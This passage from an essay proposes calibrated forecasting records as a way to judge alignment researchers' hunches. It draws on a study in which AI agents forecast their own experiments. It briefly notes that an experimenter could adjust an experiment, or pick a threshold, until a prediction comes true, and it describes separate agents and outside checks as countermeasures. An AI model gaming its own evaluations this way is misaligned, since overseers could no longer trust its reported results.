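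Kanke's results show this effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.120 for its own experiments, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.222. Astra had set itself stricter tests, and only 20% of its results passed, compared with 55% of Fable's. If each model had forecast its own pass rate every time, the scores would have been 0.160 and 0.248. Most of the gap therefore comes from how predictable the outcomes were, although Astra also beat this baseline by more than Fable did. Comparing people on the same experiments, as with Asha and Ben, is fairer.

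The choice of threshold can also decide whether a prediction comes true. In four of Kanke's cases, agents tested the same hypothesis, and AI reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three agents had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and were right, while the fourth had predicted at least 8 and was wrong. A colleague with no stake in the project's outcome could set the threshold instead.

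A researcher who runs her own experiment can also keep adjusting it until her prediction comes true. Kanke had separate agents carry out the experiments and then reran their evaluations on a new machine. A small alignment team can't do that for every experiment, but someone outside the team could check a few randomly chosen results.

Prizes would cause a different problem, because a contest that only the best forecaster wins encourages bold forecasts, even though honest ones earn the best Brier score on average. Ben would have finished far ahead of Asha if the fifth experiment had worked, so his overconfidence might have been a sensible gamble in a contest. Funders who want honest forecasts should probably use scores to decide how much to trust someone's later forecasts rather than to award grants to whoever comes first.

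### What a useful record would contain

A hunch can be tested before anyone has justified it, but only through a question with a clear answer. "There's something odd about that character" is too vague to be right or wrong. But at the start of the Assistant project, the researcher could have made predictions like these, and a sceptical colleague could have forecast the same events. The numbers are invented.

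| Prediction | Deadline | Researcher | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will have a specific question that an outside researcher thinks is worth testing | 2 months | 65% | 35% |
| Another team will use one of our findings in a safety experiment | 18 months | 30% | 15% |
| A developer will change how it trains or runs a model because of our work | 3 years | 8% | 3% |

She can fill this in without giving any reasons. If she regularly beats the colleague on the first kind of prediction, she has shown that her hunches help predict which explorations will be productive. The third kind comes closest to measuring importance, but these predictions take the longest to settle and rarely come true, so they will be the least useful for assessing her judgment. A developer might also adopt a method that doesn't make its models safer.

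To be useful to a funder, the record should also include:

- the date of each prediction, and the name of someone outside the project who will decide whether it came true
- every prediction she made, including those for projects that she abandoned
- predictions for the projects she turned down, which she can score if another team takes them on
- separate scores for experiments, for whether projects produce results, and for whether anyone uses the results

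Separate scores matter because she will make far more predictions about experiments than about anything else. Three bad predictions about which problem to work on would barely affect an average that also included a hundred good ones about training runs. Frequent scoring also gives her the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition, though most of that feedback will be about experiments.

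If a researcher makes three predictions about each of ten ideas a year, including ideas she only hears about from colleagues, she will have 120 predictions in four years. Some will still be unresolved, and the set will provide less evidence than 120 independent predictions because those about the same project tend to succeed or fail together. A funder could get a rough measure of researchers' judgment sooner by asking twenty of them to forecast the same fifty projects and comparing their accuracy. If the researchers resemble the social scientists whom DellaVigna and Vivalt studied, the most accurate won't necessarily be specialists in the topic or those who sound most sure.
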